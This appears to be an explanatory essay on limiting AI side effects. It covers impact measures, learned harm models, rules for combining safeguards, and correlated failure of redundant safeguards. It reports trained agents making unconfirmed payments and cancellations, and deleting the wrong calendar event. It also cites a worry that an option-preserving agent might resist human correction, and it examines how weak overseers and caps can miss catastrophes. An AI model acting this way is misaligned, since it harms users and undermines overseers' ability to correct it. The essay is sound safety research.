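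Anand and Saisubramanian tested the method on four simulated tasks, mostly with simulated feedback that they assumed to be accurate. The method caused about the same amount of harm as rival methods, or less. In one task, a robot had to cross a city and could not avoid damaging some grass. Its average travel cost was 49.2, compared with 36.1 for a robot that ignored side effects and 51.4 for one that knew the true penalties. The robot rightly gave up a good deal of speed to limit the damage. But when the agent learned only from approvals, whether or not they stated severity, it needed far more feedback to learn how severe the harms were.

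The three-point scale is itself a limitation. In the vase task, breaking a vase on a carpet counts as mild harm and breaking one on a hard floor counts as severe. On the same scale, deleting a clinic's only allergy records could score no higher than breaking a vase on a hard floor, and breaking two vases on a carpet would score the same as deleting the records.

### Inferring preferences from the state of a room

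People also leave evidence of what they want without being asked. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues looked for this evidence in how people have left a room in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019). If a vase stands intact in the middle of a busy room, its owner has probably been careful to walk around it.

Their algorithm takes in the current state of the room, s₀, a model of how actions change the room, and a list of features such as the number of broken vases. It looks for the weights θ on those features that best explain the room. For any proposed weights, it considers every history that could have produced s₀ and adds up their probabilities:

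p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(history | θ), summed over histories that end in s₀.

The method assumes that people usually, though not always, choose actions that serve their preferences. If people did not mind breaking vases, many possible histories would end with a broken vase, so an intact one is evidence that they do mind. The method then combines the resulting weights with the task reward.

Shah and colleagues compared this agent with one that used relative reachability, the impact measure that counts lost options. Both avoided a vase in the robot's path and a fragile toy train. Only the agent that inferred preferences picked apples without instructions, because it had seen apples in a basket. It was also the only one to put a fresh battery in the train when the task reward did not include the train, since relative reachability treats using up a battery as damage.

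The results reversed when the vase stood far from any route its owner would have taken. Her behavior then gave no evidence about the vase, so the agent assigned almost no weight to breaking it and walked straight through. Relative reachability, a value-free measure, protected the vase because it does not depend on what the owner did. In this case, the agent knew exactly where the owner had started. If it had considered many possible starting points, some of the owner's possible routes would have passed the vase.

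An estimate close to zero can thus mean either that people don't care about an effect or that they have never had a chance to show that they do. Zhang and colleagues' robot treats an unknown feature as forbidden, while Shah and colleagues' agent may treat it as harmless. The difference matters most for rare and serious harms, such as a gas explosion, because everyday life leaves little evidence of how bad they would be.

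### Norms

A norm is a rule about conduct, such as "don't read other people's mail" or "ask before throwing anything away". It only separates permitted actions from forbidden ones, usually in particular circumstances, whereas a full model of preferences gives every outcome a value and so can compare any two outcomes. Norms are therefore easier to state, check and reuse across tasks. A new employee at the clinic can follow the rule "never delete a patient record" on the first day, without knowing which records matter or why.

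An agent can learn norms by noticing which shortcuts people consistently refuse to take. If every hospital porter walks around a taped-off patch of floor when crossing it would be shorter, people probably aren't supposed to step there. But if nobody had a reason to cross the patch, their not crossing it is weak evidence of a norm. Similarly, if the vase is far from its owner's route, the owner's not knocking it over is weak evidence that they care about it.

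People can also write norms down. *Small agents should know what their tools do* gives an office assistant five of them. The assistant must get confirmation before any irreversible action, never repeat an action that creates, sends or pays for something, and read current data before changing it. It must also ask when it lacks necessary information, and use no tools when a request needs none.

Such rules are good at identifying wrong conduct but don't help much in deciding which of two wrongs is worse. Suppose one rule requires the clinic's agent to delete personal data when a patient asks, and another requires it to preserve records that doctors need for safe treatment. If a patient with a penicillin allergy asks for deletion, the agent will have to break one of the rules, and it can't tell from them which breach is worse. Either someone has to rank the rules in advance, or the agent needs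 an estimate of the harm in each case.

### Harm models built from language models

A language model has already learned from text that vases break and that penicillin can kill people who are allergic to it, so developers do not have to teach it about each object an agent might damage. They still have to turn that general knowledge into judgments that the agent will use.

One way is to train a separate cost model, which gives each answer or action a score for harm, alongside a reward model that scores helpfulness. People compare two answers and mark the more harmful one. If c(A) is the score for answer A, training adjusts the scores to fit the formula

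P(people mark A as worse than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(c(A) − c(B))).

People may also label individual answers as harmful or harmless, so that zero on the harm scale marks the boundary between the two. Developers can then train the language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping the average harm score of its answers below a limit.

Because people compare harms directly, a cost model learns a ranking, which strict approval cannot provide. But the distance between two scores reflects how consistently people agree about which harm is worse, not how much worse it is. Nearly everyone would agree that deleting two drafts is worse than deleting one, and that deleting the allergy file is worse than deleting a draft, so the model might learn similar gaps for both comparisons. A limit on average harm adds to the problem, since one very harmful action among thousands of harmless ones can barely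 raise the average.

A language model can use written principles to supply some of the labels that people would otherwise provide. It is given a principle, such as preferring the answer less likely to injure someone, and uses it to compare two answers. Its choices become training data. This is cheaper than paying people to make every comparison, but the ranking then depends on how the language model judges severity.

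A language model can also judge an agent's action before it runs, and then allow it, block it or refer it to a person. Other guards use fixed policies. *Small agents should know what their tools do* describes one called Progent, which gives each tool call only the privileges it needs, and another called POLAR, which blocks calls that are hard to reverse. A judge that blocked every possibly harmful action would make the agent useless, so its designers have to set a threshold. The judge then has to estimate how severe the harm would be, as well as detect it, because that estimate determines whether the action gets through.

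### Training agents on what their tools do

*Small agents should know what their tools do* tries to give agents this kind of caution by labeling their tools. It introduces EffectWorld, a simulated office where an assistant handles email, meetings and tasks. Every tool has one of four labels. A pure tool only calculates something, a read tool looks at data, and a write tool makes a change that can be corrected later. A destructive tool does something irreversible, because it deletes data, reaches other people or moves money. Sending an email counts as destructive because the recipient can't unread it. Before using a destructive tool, the agent must propose the action and wait for confirmation. A program can check whether the agent did so by replaying its actions, without a human or a language model to judge them.

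The main experiment used Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Before training, it completed 53 percent of 498 office tasks and took 94 destructive actions without confirmation. After training on correct examples, it completed 99 percent and took no destructive actions without confirmation.

The researchers then tested the model in an online shop with tools it had never seen. The best basic version of the training raised its success rate there from 74 to 83 percent, but unconfirmed payments, cancellations and refunds rose from 7 to 24 across 547 tasks. Every trained version in this comparison paid without asking first in at least 13 of the 28 tasks that requested a purchase.

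This is partly because the agent never saw the labels during this training, so it seems to have learned to ask before using particular tools, not before doing irreversible things. The researchers tried writing the effects into the tool descriptions and renaming some tools during training. Unconfirmed actions in the shop fell only from 24 to 19, too small a drop to be clear evidence of improvement. Another version, trained to decline requests that its tools could not serve, took 64 such actions. A good result on familiar tools is therefore weak evidence that an agent will recognize the same harm elsewhere.

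The labels would help in the clinic, where a well-trained agent would have to ask before deleting the allergy file because that action is labeled destructive. But sending a lunch invitation is also labeled destructive, because the label records only whether people can undo an action, which is one part of how much harm it does. A person who confirms dozens of routine emails a day needs some sign when a request could do more harm. The label also doesn't show whether the agent has chosen the right target. One trained agent deleted the wrong event in 12 of 29 tests where two calendar events had the same name.

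### How well do language models rank severity?

*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks for agent safety usually sort harms by type or record whether an attack succeeded, so most of them don't test how well a model ranks harms by severity. R-Judge, for example, tests whether a language model can tell a safe record of an agent's actions from an unsafe one. A model could do this perfectly and still be unable to tell which of two unsafe records is worse. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* proposes grading the tool calls that agents actually make on an ordered severity scale, using both fixed rules and a panel of language models, and checking how reliable the panel is.

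Even a graded score may not rank harms by size. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) scores an agent's actions from 3 (almost no chance of harm) down to 0 (likely severe harm). An action scores 1 if it will likely have a mild bad outcome or possibly have a severe one. This is a sensible way to summarize risk, but someone who sees only the score can't tell how severe the harm would be.

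*CAPSafe* (2026), a benchmark of hazards for robots, offers more direct evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 each rated the severity of the hazards from 1 to 10. The rank correlation between their ratings was 0.94, where 1 means an identical order. The researchers averaged the two ratings and divided the hazards into four levels, from low to severe. People who were shown 30 pairs of hazards from different levels agreed with the models' order in 28. Another model, GPT-5.2, agreed in 84 percent of all such pairs.

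These results are encouraging for everyday harm because language models' judgments of severity broadly match people's, while the agents of 2018 had no way to judge severity. But 30 pairs is a small sample, consistent with a true rate of agreement from about 79 to 98 percent. The two harms in each pair came from different levels, so the check doesn't test order within a level. GPT-5.2 disagreed with the order of about one pair in six. Two language models may also agree because they learned the same mistake from similar text.

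A high rank correlation can also hide the error that matters most to the division of labor. If two raters order 100 hazards identically, except that one ranks the other's worst hazard as the least severe, their rank correlation is still 0.94. Nothing suggests that this happened in *CAPSafe*, but the correlation alone could not rule it out. To check, researchers would need to report how often a model gives a low rating to something that people consider severe.

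Ratings of robot hazards may also be easier than ratings of software actions. A hot stove looks dangerous in almost any description, while deleting a file may be trivial or deadly depending on facts outside the command, such as whether a backup exists. *AURA-Eval* (2026) provides a way to test this by varying one source of severity in a scenario at a time while keeping the agent's steps the same. It can change what the action directly produces, how far the effects spread, how vulnerable the target is, what else depends on it, whether anyone can intervene and whether the damage is reversible. In the clinic, a similar test would keep the deletion command the same and vary only whether a second copy of the allergy records existed. A good harm model should rate the deletion as much worse when there is no second copy.

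## Ways of joining the two layers

The coarse limit measures impact and the learned model estimates harm, so designers need a rule for combining both with the task reward to select a single plan. They can subtract both numbers from the reward, or use the limit to rule out some plans and let the learned model choose among the rest. They can also give one layer strict priority over the other, or put the learned scores inside the impact measure. The choice matters because the same numbers can lead to a safe plan under one rule and a disastrous one under another.

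### The chemical plant

Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant. It is rewarded for its rate of production and can choose among several reactions, each of which produces different waste. Its designers penalize it for the mass of waste released, compared with an idle plant. The penalty per ton is the same for harmless waste, such as oxygen, as for toxic waste, so the AI may prefer a reaction that releases a small amount of toxic waste to one that releases a larger amount of harmless waste.

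We can compare the designs using invented numbers, with harm and reward in the same units. Suppose the plant can also run a third reaction, C, which is highly productive and disastrous, and that a learned model rates the first two reactions correctly but badly underestimates the harm from C.

| Plan | Reward | Waste (tons) | True harm | Estimated harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
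| A (toxic) | 10 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| B (harmless) | 9 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| C (disaster) | 20 | 100 | 200 | 5 |

Subtracting true harm from reward gives 4 for A, 9 for B and −180 for C, so the plant should run B.

The agent needs both layers to pick B. With a penalty of λ = 0.5 per ton and no learned model, A scores 9, B scores 5 and C scores −30, so the agent picks A. It would not pick B at any other weight, because A has a higher reward and less waste than B. With the learned model alone, A scores 4, B scores 9 and C scores 15, so the agent picks C.

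### Adding both penalties to the reward

The simplest combination subtracts both penalties:

score = reward − λ · waste − estimated harm.

The agent's choice then depends on λ.

| λ | Plan chosen |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.065 | C |
| About 0.065 to 0.83 | B |
| About 0.83 to 2 | A |
| Above 2 | Idle |

With the sum, the agent can choose B, but a higher λ is not always safer. Above 0.83, the penalty on B's extra waste outweighs the learned model's penalty on A, and the agent switches to the toxic reaction. This is a problem for designers who start with a high λ and lower it, because just below 2 they would see a productive plant with very little waste and might well stop there.

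As with an impact penalty alone, a large enough reward for the disaster removes the safe range. Here that happens if the reward for C rises above about 91, because any weight high enough to rule out C would then also make A look better than B.

Addition also requires the learned model's estimates to be on the same scale as the task reward, and a model trained only on comparisons between harms does not provide such a scale. Similarly, λ has to convert tons of waste into units of reward.

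### A hard cap, then the learned model

Suppose the designers instead forbid any plan that releases more than 20 tons, which rules out C. The agent then subtracts estimated harm from reward for the remaining plans and picks B, which scores 9 against 4 for A. Any cap from 8 tons to just under 100 gives the same result, however large C's reward is. A cap between 2 and 8 tons would be too strict, because it would also rule out B and leave A as the best choice.

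This design follows the division of labor most closely. The learned model never scores C, so its error of 195 doesn't affect the choice. But the cap stops C only because C is heavy. If 15 tons of a more poisonous substance could cause the same disaster, C would pass the cap and be chosen.

Research on training neural networks also offers some support for using constraints instead of fixed penalties. *Position* (2025), which argues for that change, shows that constrained methods can reach solutions that no fixed penalty weight can. In one comparison, a constrained method reached 84 percent accuracy at the required constraint level. The penalty weight that came closest to that level also satisfied the constraint, but with only 74 percent accuracy.

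In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Balogh (2026) gives a simple explanation of why penalties fail. The paper takes up Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that developers should give AI something like maternal instincts. In its small simulated world, an agent can either bring water to thirsty people, which earns a reward of 3, or do its own task. If neglecting someone costs a fixed penalty c, the agent prefers neglect as soon as its own task pays more than 3 + c. A penalty of 1,000 only raises that threshold to 1,003. A veto, which removes the harmful action from the agent's choices, works however large the reward.

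A fixed penalty can work as well as a veto if rewards are bounded. Balogh proves that when the agent's values for its actions all lie between −M and M, a penalty larger than 2M always keeps it to the permitted actions. In the plant, reward minus estimated harm ranges from 0 to 15, so a penalty of more than 15 for breaking the cap would work as well as the cap.

Balogh's veto uses a learned measure that scores each action's acceptability from 0 to 1. The agent may take any action that scores at least 0.5, and it chooses among them using its own reward. This reverses the roles in the plant example, where a value-free cap removes plans and the learned model helps choose among the rest. A learned veto would not necessarily save the plant, since a threshold that allowed an estimated harm of 5 would let plan C through.

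The simulated world also shows that a veto on immediate harm can come too late, a weakness that any cap may share. Suppose the available water is poisoned and someone needs a drink within two steps. The veto lets the agent spend the first step on its own task, because that harms nobody yet, but on the second step the agent can only serve poison or miss the deadline. A veto that also covers later harm makes the agent replace the water first. Similarly, a cap on waste has to take effect before the plant starts a reaction that nobody can stop at 20 tons.

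Designers must also decide what happens if every option breaks the cap. The plant can always stand idle, but Lindner and colleagues point out that an AI driving on a highway will probably crash if it does nothing. In such cases, Balogh's rule permits only the actions with the highest acceptability score. An impact cap could likewise fall back on the option with the least impact, although that option may not be the least harmful.

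### Strict priority

Under strict priority, the agent compares plans on its first objective and uses the second only to break ties. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) explain in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* that even a tiny improvement in the first objective therefore outweighs a large improvement in the second. In their example, an agent gives up a high reward to take a route with a lower chance of an unsafe outcome. When two routes are equally safe, it takes the more rewarding one. In general, a single reward number cannot represent this kind of preference.

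Agents can learn to follow such an order. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) developed learning methods for it, proved that the methods converge to the right behavior, and used them to impose safety constraints. Deciding which objective to put first is harder.

If the plant's designers put low waste first, the agent will stand idle, because idling releases nothing and every other plan releases something. The same problem arises when the first objective is to avoid any chance of catastrophe. Shakerinava and colleagues consider an outcome so bad that any probability of it makes a plan worse than every safe plan. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives the example of a robot that refuses to take the car to fetch coffee because doing so would violate a higher rule against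 killing. But every car trip carries some risk of killing someone, so a robot that gave priority to even the smallest difference in that risk would never drive.

Designers can avoid this by ignoring small differences. If they count all waste up to 20 tons as equally acceptable, B becomes possible again, and the first objective is then equivalent to the hard cap.

Putting estimated harm first works surprisingly well in the plant. Idle and B both have an estimated harm of 0, and B wins the tie because its reward is higher. C loses because its estimated harm is above 0, even though the estimate is far too low. With this order, the learned model only needs to detect that C does some harm, so its poor ranking of C does not matter.

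However, this result depends on an exact tie. If the model estimated B's harm at 0.01, the agent would do nothing. A trained model's estimates will rarely be exactly equal, so designers would have to allow some slack by letting the agent consider any plan whose estimated harm is close enough to the lowest. A slack of 1 would let the agent consider B, but a slack of 5 would also let it consider C.

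Saisubramanian and colleagues' agent uses the opposite order, putting the task first and reducing harm only within a set loss of reward. In the plant, it could consider B only if it were allowed to lose 11 of the maximum reward of 20. If it could lose only 10, it would choose between A and C and pick C, because the model rates C as slightly less harmful.

Nayebi (2025) makes a more elaborate proposal in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. A corrigible agent lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi scores actions on five objectives, in descending order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, having low impact and doing the task. The low-impact objective is a version of AUP for agents that cannot observe everything around them. The total score is a weighted sum of the five objectives. Because the task reward has an upper bound,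 Nayebi can set the weights far enough apart that the task never outweighs the safety objectives.

The proposal also allows for learned objectives. For a single decision, Nayebi proves that the probability of a safety failure is at most

C · (planning error + 4 · model error),

where C is a constant that depends on the gaps between the weights. The model error in this formula is the largest difference between the learned score and the true score in any situation. A model can be accurate almost everywhere and still have a very large error of this kind. The plant's learned model is wrong about only one plan, but it is wrong by 195 when the highest reward is 20. The theorem offers little reassurance in a case like that.

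### Learned scores inside the impact measure

The fourth design uses human preferences to decide what counts as impact. Victoria Krakovna thinks this is acceptable, and the general form of many impact measures leaves room for it. Lindner and colleagues write the deviation between two states as

d(s, s′) = Σ_x w_x · f(V_x(s′) − V_x(s)).

Here V_x is the value of a state for goal x, w_x is the weight on that goal, and f determines whether the measure counts losses, gains or both. AUP uses equal weights. Designers could instead learn the weights from people, or choose goals that people care about.

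Lindner and colleagues warned that this brings back the original difficulty, since the designers then need goals that reflect human values well in every state the agent might reach. Krakovna said on AXRP that she was not certain it would be easier than learning human values in general. She thought it might at least make the agent's reward easier to interpret, because one part would explicitly be about low impact.

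In the plant, an obvious way to do this is to weight each ton of waste by its estimated toxicity. Dividing estimated harm by mass gives 3 per ton for A, 0 for B and 0.05 for C. The weighted waste is then 6, 0 and 5, the same as the estimated harm. C now has less measured impact than A, and a cap of 20 would permit it. A cap on the original measure could stop C because every ton counted, and the learned weights remove that protection.

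A minimum weight would restore it. If every ton counts for at least 0.5, the weighted waste is 6 for A, 4 for B and 50 for C. A cap of 20 rules out C again, and a penalty with λ = 1 leads the agent to choose B. The learned model can still make the limit stricter for toxic waste, but a hundred tons of any waste will always count for at least 50.

### Calibrated Collective Oversight

Overman and Bayati used learned scores in this way in Calibrated Collective Oversight, a method they published in May 2026. A main agent rates how useful each available action would be, and several overseers, which can be smaller language models, score the same actions. The method borrows the AUP penalty but replaces attainable rewards with the overseers' scores:

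Δ(s, a) = Σ_i |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀)|.

Here q_i is the score from overseer i, and a₀ is a cautious baseline action, such as deferring to a person. The agent takes the action with the highest usefulness minus λ · Δ. The penalty grows whenever the overseers' scores for an action differ from their scores for the baseline, so the overseers don't have to agree on what the agent should do.

The method then adjusts λ after every action:

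new λ = old λ + η · (ℓ − α).

The loss ℓ measures how bad the outcome was on a scale from 0 to 1, α is the target for the average loss, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.1, a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.09 and a loss of 0 lowers it by 0.01, so nine actions with no loss offset one with a loss of 1.

Overman and Bayati prove that after n actions the average loss is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/n,

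where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight high enough to make the agent always choose the baseline. This holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary has chosen. It assumes that the baseline itself causes no loss and that the method observes every loss correctly. The guarantee can also take a while to become useful. If λ̄ is 1, λ₀ is 0 and η is 0.1, the bound is 11 percentage points above the target after 100 actions and about 1 point above it after 1,000.

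They tested the method on text adventure games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that labels choices involving harm, deception, theft and other ethical violations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the games, and five overseers running on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 each scored a different ethical concern. The baseline was the available choice with the fewest violations, and the loss counted only violations beyond that minimum.

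In one game, the violation rate was 21.5 percent without the penalty and 10.9 percent with a target of 10 percent. The average reward fell only from 54 to 49, while an agent that always chose the baseline earned 35. In a second game, the violation rate fell from 30 to 8.2 percent with the same target, and the agent kept 76 percent of its reward. Weaker models can evidently restrain a stronger one in this setting. But Sonnet 4.5 also counted the violations, so any that Sonnet missed had no effect on λ.

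The method depends on overseers that can tell a harmful action from the baseline. To make the agent prefer the baseline, the weight λ must exceed the harmful action's extra usefulness divided by its penalty. In the plant, C is worth 20 more than idling. If a single overseer estimates its harm at 5, λ must exceed 4. With the correct figure of 200, λ would only need to exceed 0.1. If the overseer scored C the same as idling, no λ would make the agent prefer idling.

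Adjusting λ can make up for weak overseers, but only after losses have occurred. Overman and Bayati say that controlling a long-run rate is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes, and they recommend also monitoring individual actions for extreme risks.

This is a serious limitation for the two-safeguard proposal. One catastrophe in 10,000 actions is a rate of 0.01 percent, far below a target of 10 percent. A long run without losses also lowers λ, so the agent may be barely restrained when it first has the chance to cause a catastrophe. And because the loss cannot exceed 1, a catastrophe raises λ no more than any other full violation. The method looks promising for everyday harm, but the plant would still need a separate cap to stop C.

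### Keeping options open until the objective is known

Designers can also rely on the two layers at different times. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) studied what they call delayed specification, in which an agent learns its true objective only later. One of their examples is an Uber driver without a passenger, who does best to wait within easy reach of many likely customers.

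Until it learns the objective, the agent should balance two things. It should do well by its current best guess, and it should stay able to pursue whatever the objective turns out to be. Suppose that at every step there is a probability p that the designer reveals the true objective. The agent should then act as if its reward in state s were

(1 − p) · R̄(s) + p · V̄(s).

R̄(s) is the average reward of the state across all the objectives the agent considers possible. V̄(s) is how well the agent could do from that state, on average, once it knew the objective. The agent should discount future rewards more heavily when p is higher, because it expects to follow this interim plan for less time.

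Turner and colleagues rewrote this as a reward minus a penalty for losing options compared with doing nothing. The penalty weight λ is then p/(1 − p), which is about 0.11 if p is 10 percent and 1 if p is 50 percent. This gives λ a meaning it usually lacks, because it now reflects how soon the agent expects to learn the true objective. The sooner the agent expects to learn it, the more it should protect its options. If it never expects to learn more, it should follow its best guess of the objective.

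In the plant, the designers might be waiting for a laboratory to report which wastes are toxic. The agent could store its waste in tanks until the report arrives, then release only the harmless kinds. It would rely mostly on the coarse layer before the report and mostly on the learned layer afterward.

The experiments compared AUP with an ordinary agent in two grid worlds, with the true objective revealed after 10 of 20 steps. In one world, where the agent could push a crate irretrievably into a corner, AUP did better on 78 percent of 1,000 random objectives. In the other, where the agent could bump into a person, AUP did better on only 49 percent, and the researchers were unsure why. In both worlds, AUP had a very large advantage when the true objective penalized the side effect. When the true objective rewarded it, AUP did only slightly worse than the ordinary agent, because it had kept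 both possibilities open, as the theory recommends.

A drawback of using the theory to prevent catastrophe is that its formula rewards the agent for gaining options as well as for keeping them, whereas AUP penalizes large gains. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that an agent seeking to preserve its own options might prevent people from correcting it. They also had not shown that AUP is the best solution to the problem they defined.

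The model also assumes that the designer eventually reveals the complete and correct objective. A learned harm model has no equivalent point, because it improves gradually and may still contain serious errors when its developers consider it finished. Matthew Barnett's household AI, whose impact penalty fades as the AI learns what people want, has the same problem. If the plant's designers removed the cap once the harm model had rated A and B correctly, the agent would switch to C.

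## What independent failure would mean and how much it would buy

The chemical plant's cap protects against errors in the harm model as long as the designers leave the cap on. It adds less protection the more often the cap and the model miss the same disaster.

### Redundancy and division of labor

Two safeguards are redundant for a harm only if each could stop it alone. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) uses the word this way in discussing defense in depth, the engineering practice of stacking protections in case some fail. Under a division of labor, safeguards have different jobs, so they are redundant only where those jobs overlap.

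Suppose each layer misses 1 percent of the harms it should catch. A limit set for catastrophes is designed to allow small harms like broken vases, so only the learned model can stop everyday harms, and 1 percent of them get through whether or not the layers fail independently. Either layer might stop a catastrophe, so if they fail independently, only 1 catastrophic plan in 10,000 gets past both. Harms between these cases, like the deleted allergy file, may have no working safeguard.

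Independence therefore helps only with catastrophes, and only if the learned model can stop one on its own. For example, the chemical plant's cap allows the 15-ton poison reaction, so only the learned model could stop it. If that reaction earned a reward of 20, the model would have to rate its harm above 11 for the agent to prefer the harmless reaction, which scores 9.

### The covariance formula

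Multiplying the two failure rates gives the chance that both fail only if the failures are independent. Otherwise the result can be badly wrong. Dung and Mai imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time. All ten fail together once in 10 billion cases if they fail independently, but 10 percent of the time if they always fail in the same cases, which means nine of them add no protection.

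For two layers, let a(x) be the chance that the coarse limit fails in situation x, and b(x) the chance that the learned model does. If the failures are independent within any one situation, then across all situations

P(both fail) = E[a] · E[b] + Cov(a, b).

E[a] and E[b] are the average failure rates. The covariance, Cov(a, b), is positive if the layers tend to fail more often in the same situations and negative if one tends to fail more often where the other fails less often.

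Suppose each layer fails 1 percent of the time on average. With zero covariance, both fail in 1 case in 10,000. Now suppose that 2 percent of situations are hard, and that each layer fails in 40 percent of those but in only 0.2 percent of the rest. Each layer's average is still about 1 percent, but the chance that both fail is

0.02 × 0.4² + 0.98 × 0.002² ≈ 0.0032.

The joint failure rate is now 0.32 percent, about 32 times higher than before, and nearly all of these failures come from the hard situations. Adding the second layer now cuts failures by a factor of three instead of a hundred.

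In this example, the same situations are hard for both layers. If each layer instead had its own 2 percent of hard situations, the result would depend on how much the two sets overlap.

| Share of one layer's hard situations that are also hard for the other | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 28,000 |
| 2 percent (the overlap expected by chance) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 percent | 1 in 2,800 |
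| 50 percent | 1 in 620 |
| All | 1 in 310 |

Arguing that the layers should not fail together because they use different information means claiming that this overlap is small. It has to be very small, since even a 10 percent overlap makes the joint failure rate more than three times what it would be if the layers failed independently.

On the other hand, a crude second layer can be as valuable as an accurate one if it fails in different situations from the first layer. A second layer that failed 32 percent of the time, equally often in easy and hard situations, would also bring the joint rate to 0.32 percent. This is a good argument for pairing a learned model with a coarse limit instead of a second learned model. Dung and Mai similarly think research should often favor safeguards that fail in different conditions over ones that fail less often. But the second layer can still be too crude.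 If it failed half the time, the joint rate would be 0.5 percent even with zero covariance.

### Experiments with separately written programs

Engineers have studied the independence assumption closely in software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs every version and takes a majority vote. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared their output with that of a heavily tested reference program.

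Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases. If their failures had been independent, their individual failure rates would imply only about 127 such cases. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases.

Students at both universities made the same mistakes. More than one, for example, overlooked one of the ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. This made one program fail on 231 cases and another on 37, all of which were among the 231.

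Redundancy still helped. In *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of this research, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) report that voting systems of three of these programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. However, some trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so the average is a poor guide to any particular system.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students. The agents used 23 different models and wrote 69 programs, 48 of which passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from especially hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Having the programs vote in groups of three still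 reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

The pattern also holds for a wider range of tasks. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested programs from 12 models on 224 problems. Voting among three or five programs gave less than half the improvement it would have given if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30 percent of it when all the programs came from one model.

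### Why separate work does not make failures independent

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how such results could arise. Imagine all the programs that people might write to a given specification, and let θ(x) be the share of them that fail on input x. If someone draws two programs at random from this population, the chance that both fail on a random input is

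E[θ]² + Var(θ).

This is the covariance formula for two layers with the same pattern of difficulty, because the covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance. A variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard, so even programmers who never communicate should be expected to write programs that fail together more often than independence would predict.

Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins that each come up tails 40 percent of the time under one condition and 60 percent under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin comes up tails half the time. Neither coin affects the other, but both come up tails 26 percent of the time, rather than the 25 percent expected if they were independent.

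The difference is much larger when failures are rare. In one of their calculations, the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and no input causes more than a tenth of the programs to fail. A vote among five programs then reduces failures about a hundredfold, whereas it would reduce them more than 100,000-fold if the programs failed independently.

The variance appears because both programs come from the same population. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods, such as different programming languages or testing routines. Each method has its own pattern of difficulty, so the covariance of the two patterns replaces the variance. Other things being equal, two programs produced by different methods should fail together less often than two produced by the same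 method.

The covariance could even be negative, as in the first row of the table, but Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming this in a real system. They were also cautious about safeguards that use different inputs, such as a reactor's temperature and its pressure. Different sensors are less likely to break together, but the designers of the two safeguards may still find the same emergencies hard to handle. The same caution applies to an impact measure that counts options and a harm model that learns from people's ratings. Their different inputs are a reason to expect different hard cases, but only evidence about their actual failures can show how much those cases overlap.

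### A simple safeguard that might be perfect

The closest engineering parallel to a simple limit beside a learned model is the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it is free of faults. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, and either one can shut down the reactor. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, showed that such a simple backup makes a different calculation possible. Instead of estimating how often it fails, assessors can estimate the probability that it is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one emergency in which it would fail. Their argument has four steps:

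1. The reactor is in danger only if the main system fails in an emergency and the backup is imperfect.
2. Assume, pessimistically, that an imperfect backup fails whenever the main system does.
3. Whether the backup is imperfect is a fact about its whole design, so it is the same in every emergency. If the failure rates are known, a failure of the main system in one emergency gives no information about it.
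4. The chance that both fail is therefore at most p_A · p_B, where p_A is the main system's failure rate and p_B is the probability that the backup is imperfect.

There is no covariance term, because p_B does not depend on how hard the emergency is. Assessors may still worry about faults common to both systems, such as a misunderstanding of what the reactor needs. Littlewood and Rushby cover these with a separate probability, C:

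P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) · p_A · p_B.

In their example, p_A is 1 in 1,000, p_B is 1 in 100 and C is 1 in 100,000, which gives a total of about 2 in 100,000. Half of that comes from C. If engineers reduced both p_A and p_B to 1 in 10,000, the product of the two would fall a thousandfold, but the total would fall only by about half.

### What carries over to AI agents

This result would be very useful for the two-safeguard proposal, because designers could multiply the two probabilities without knowing which situations are hard for the learned model. They would only need good evidence that the coarse limit was perfect. But a perfect limit would have to stop every catastrophe, which requires much more than calculating an impact measure correctly.

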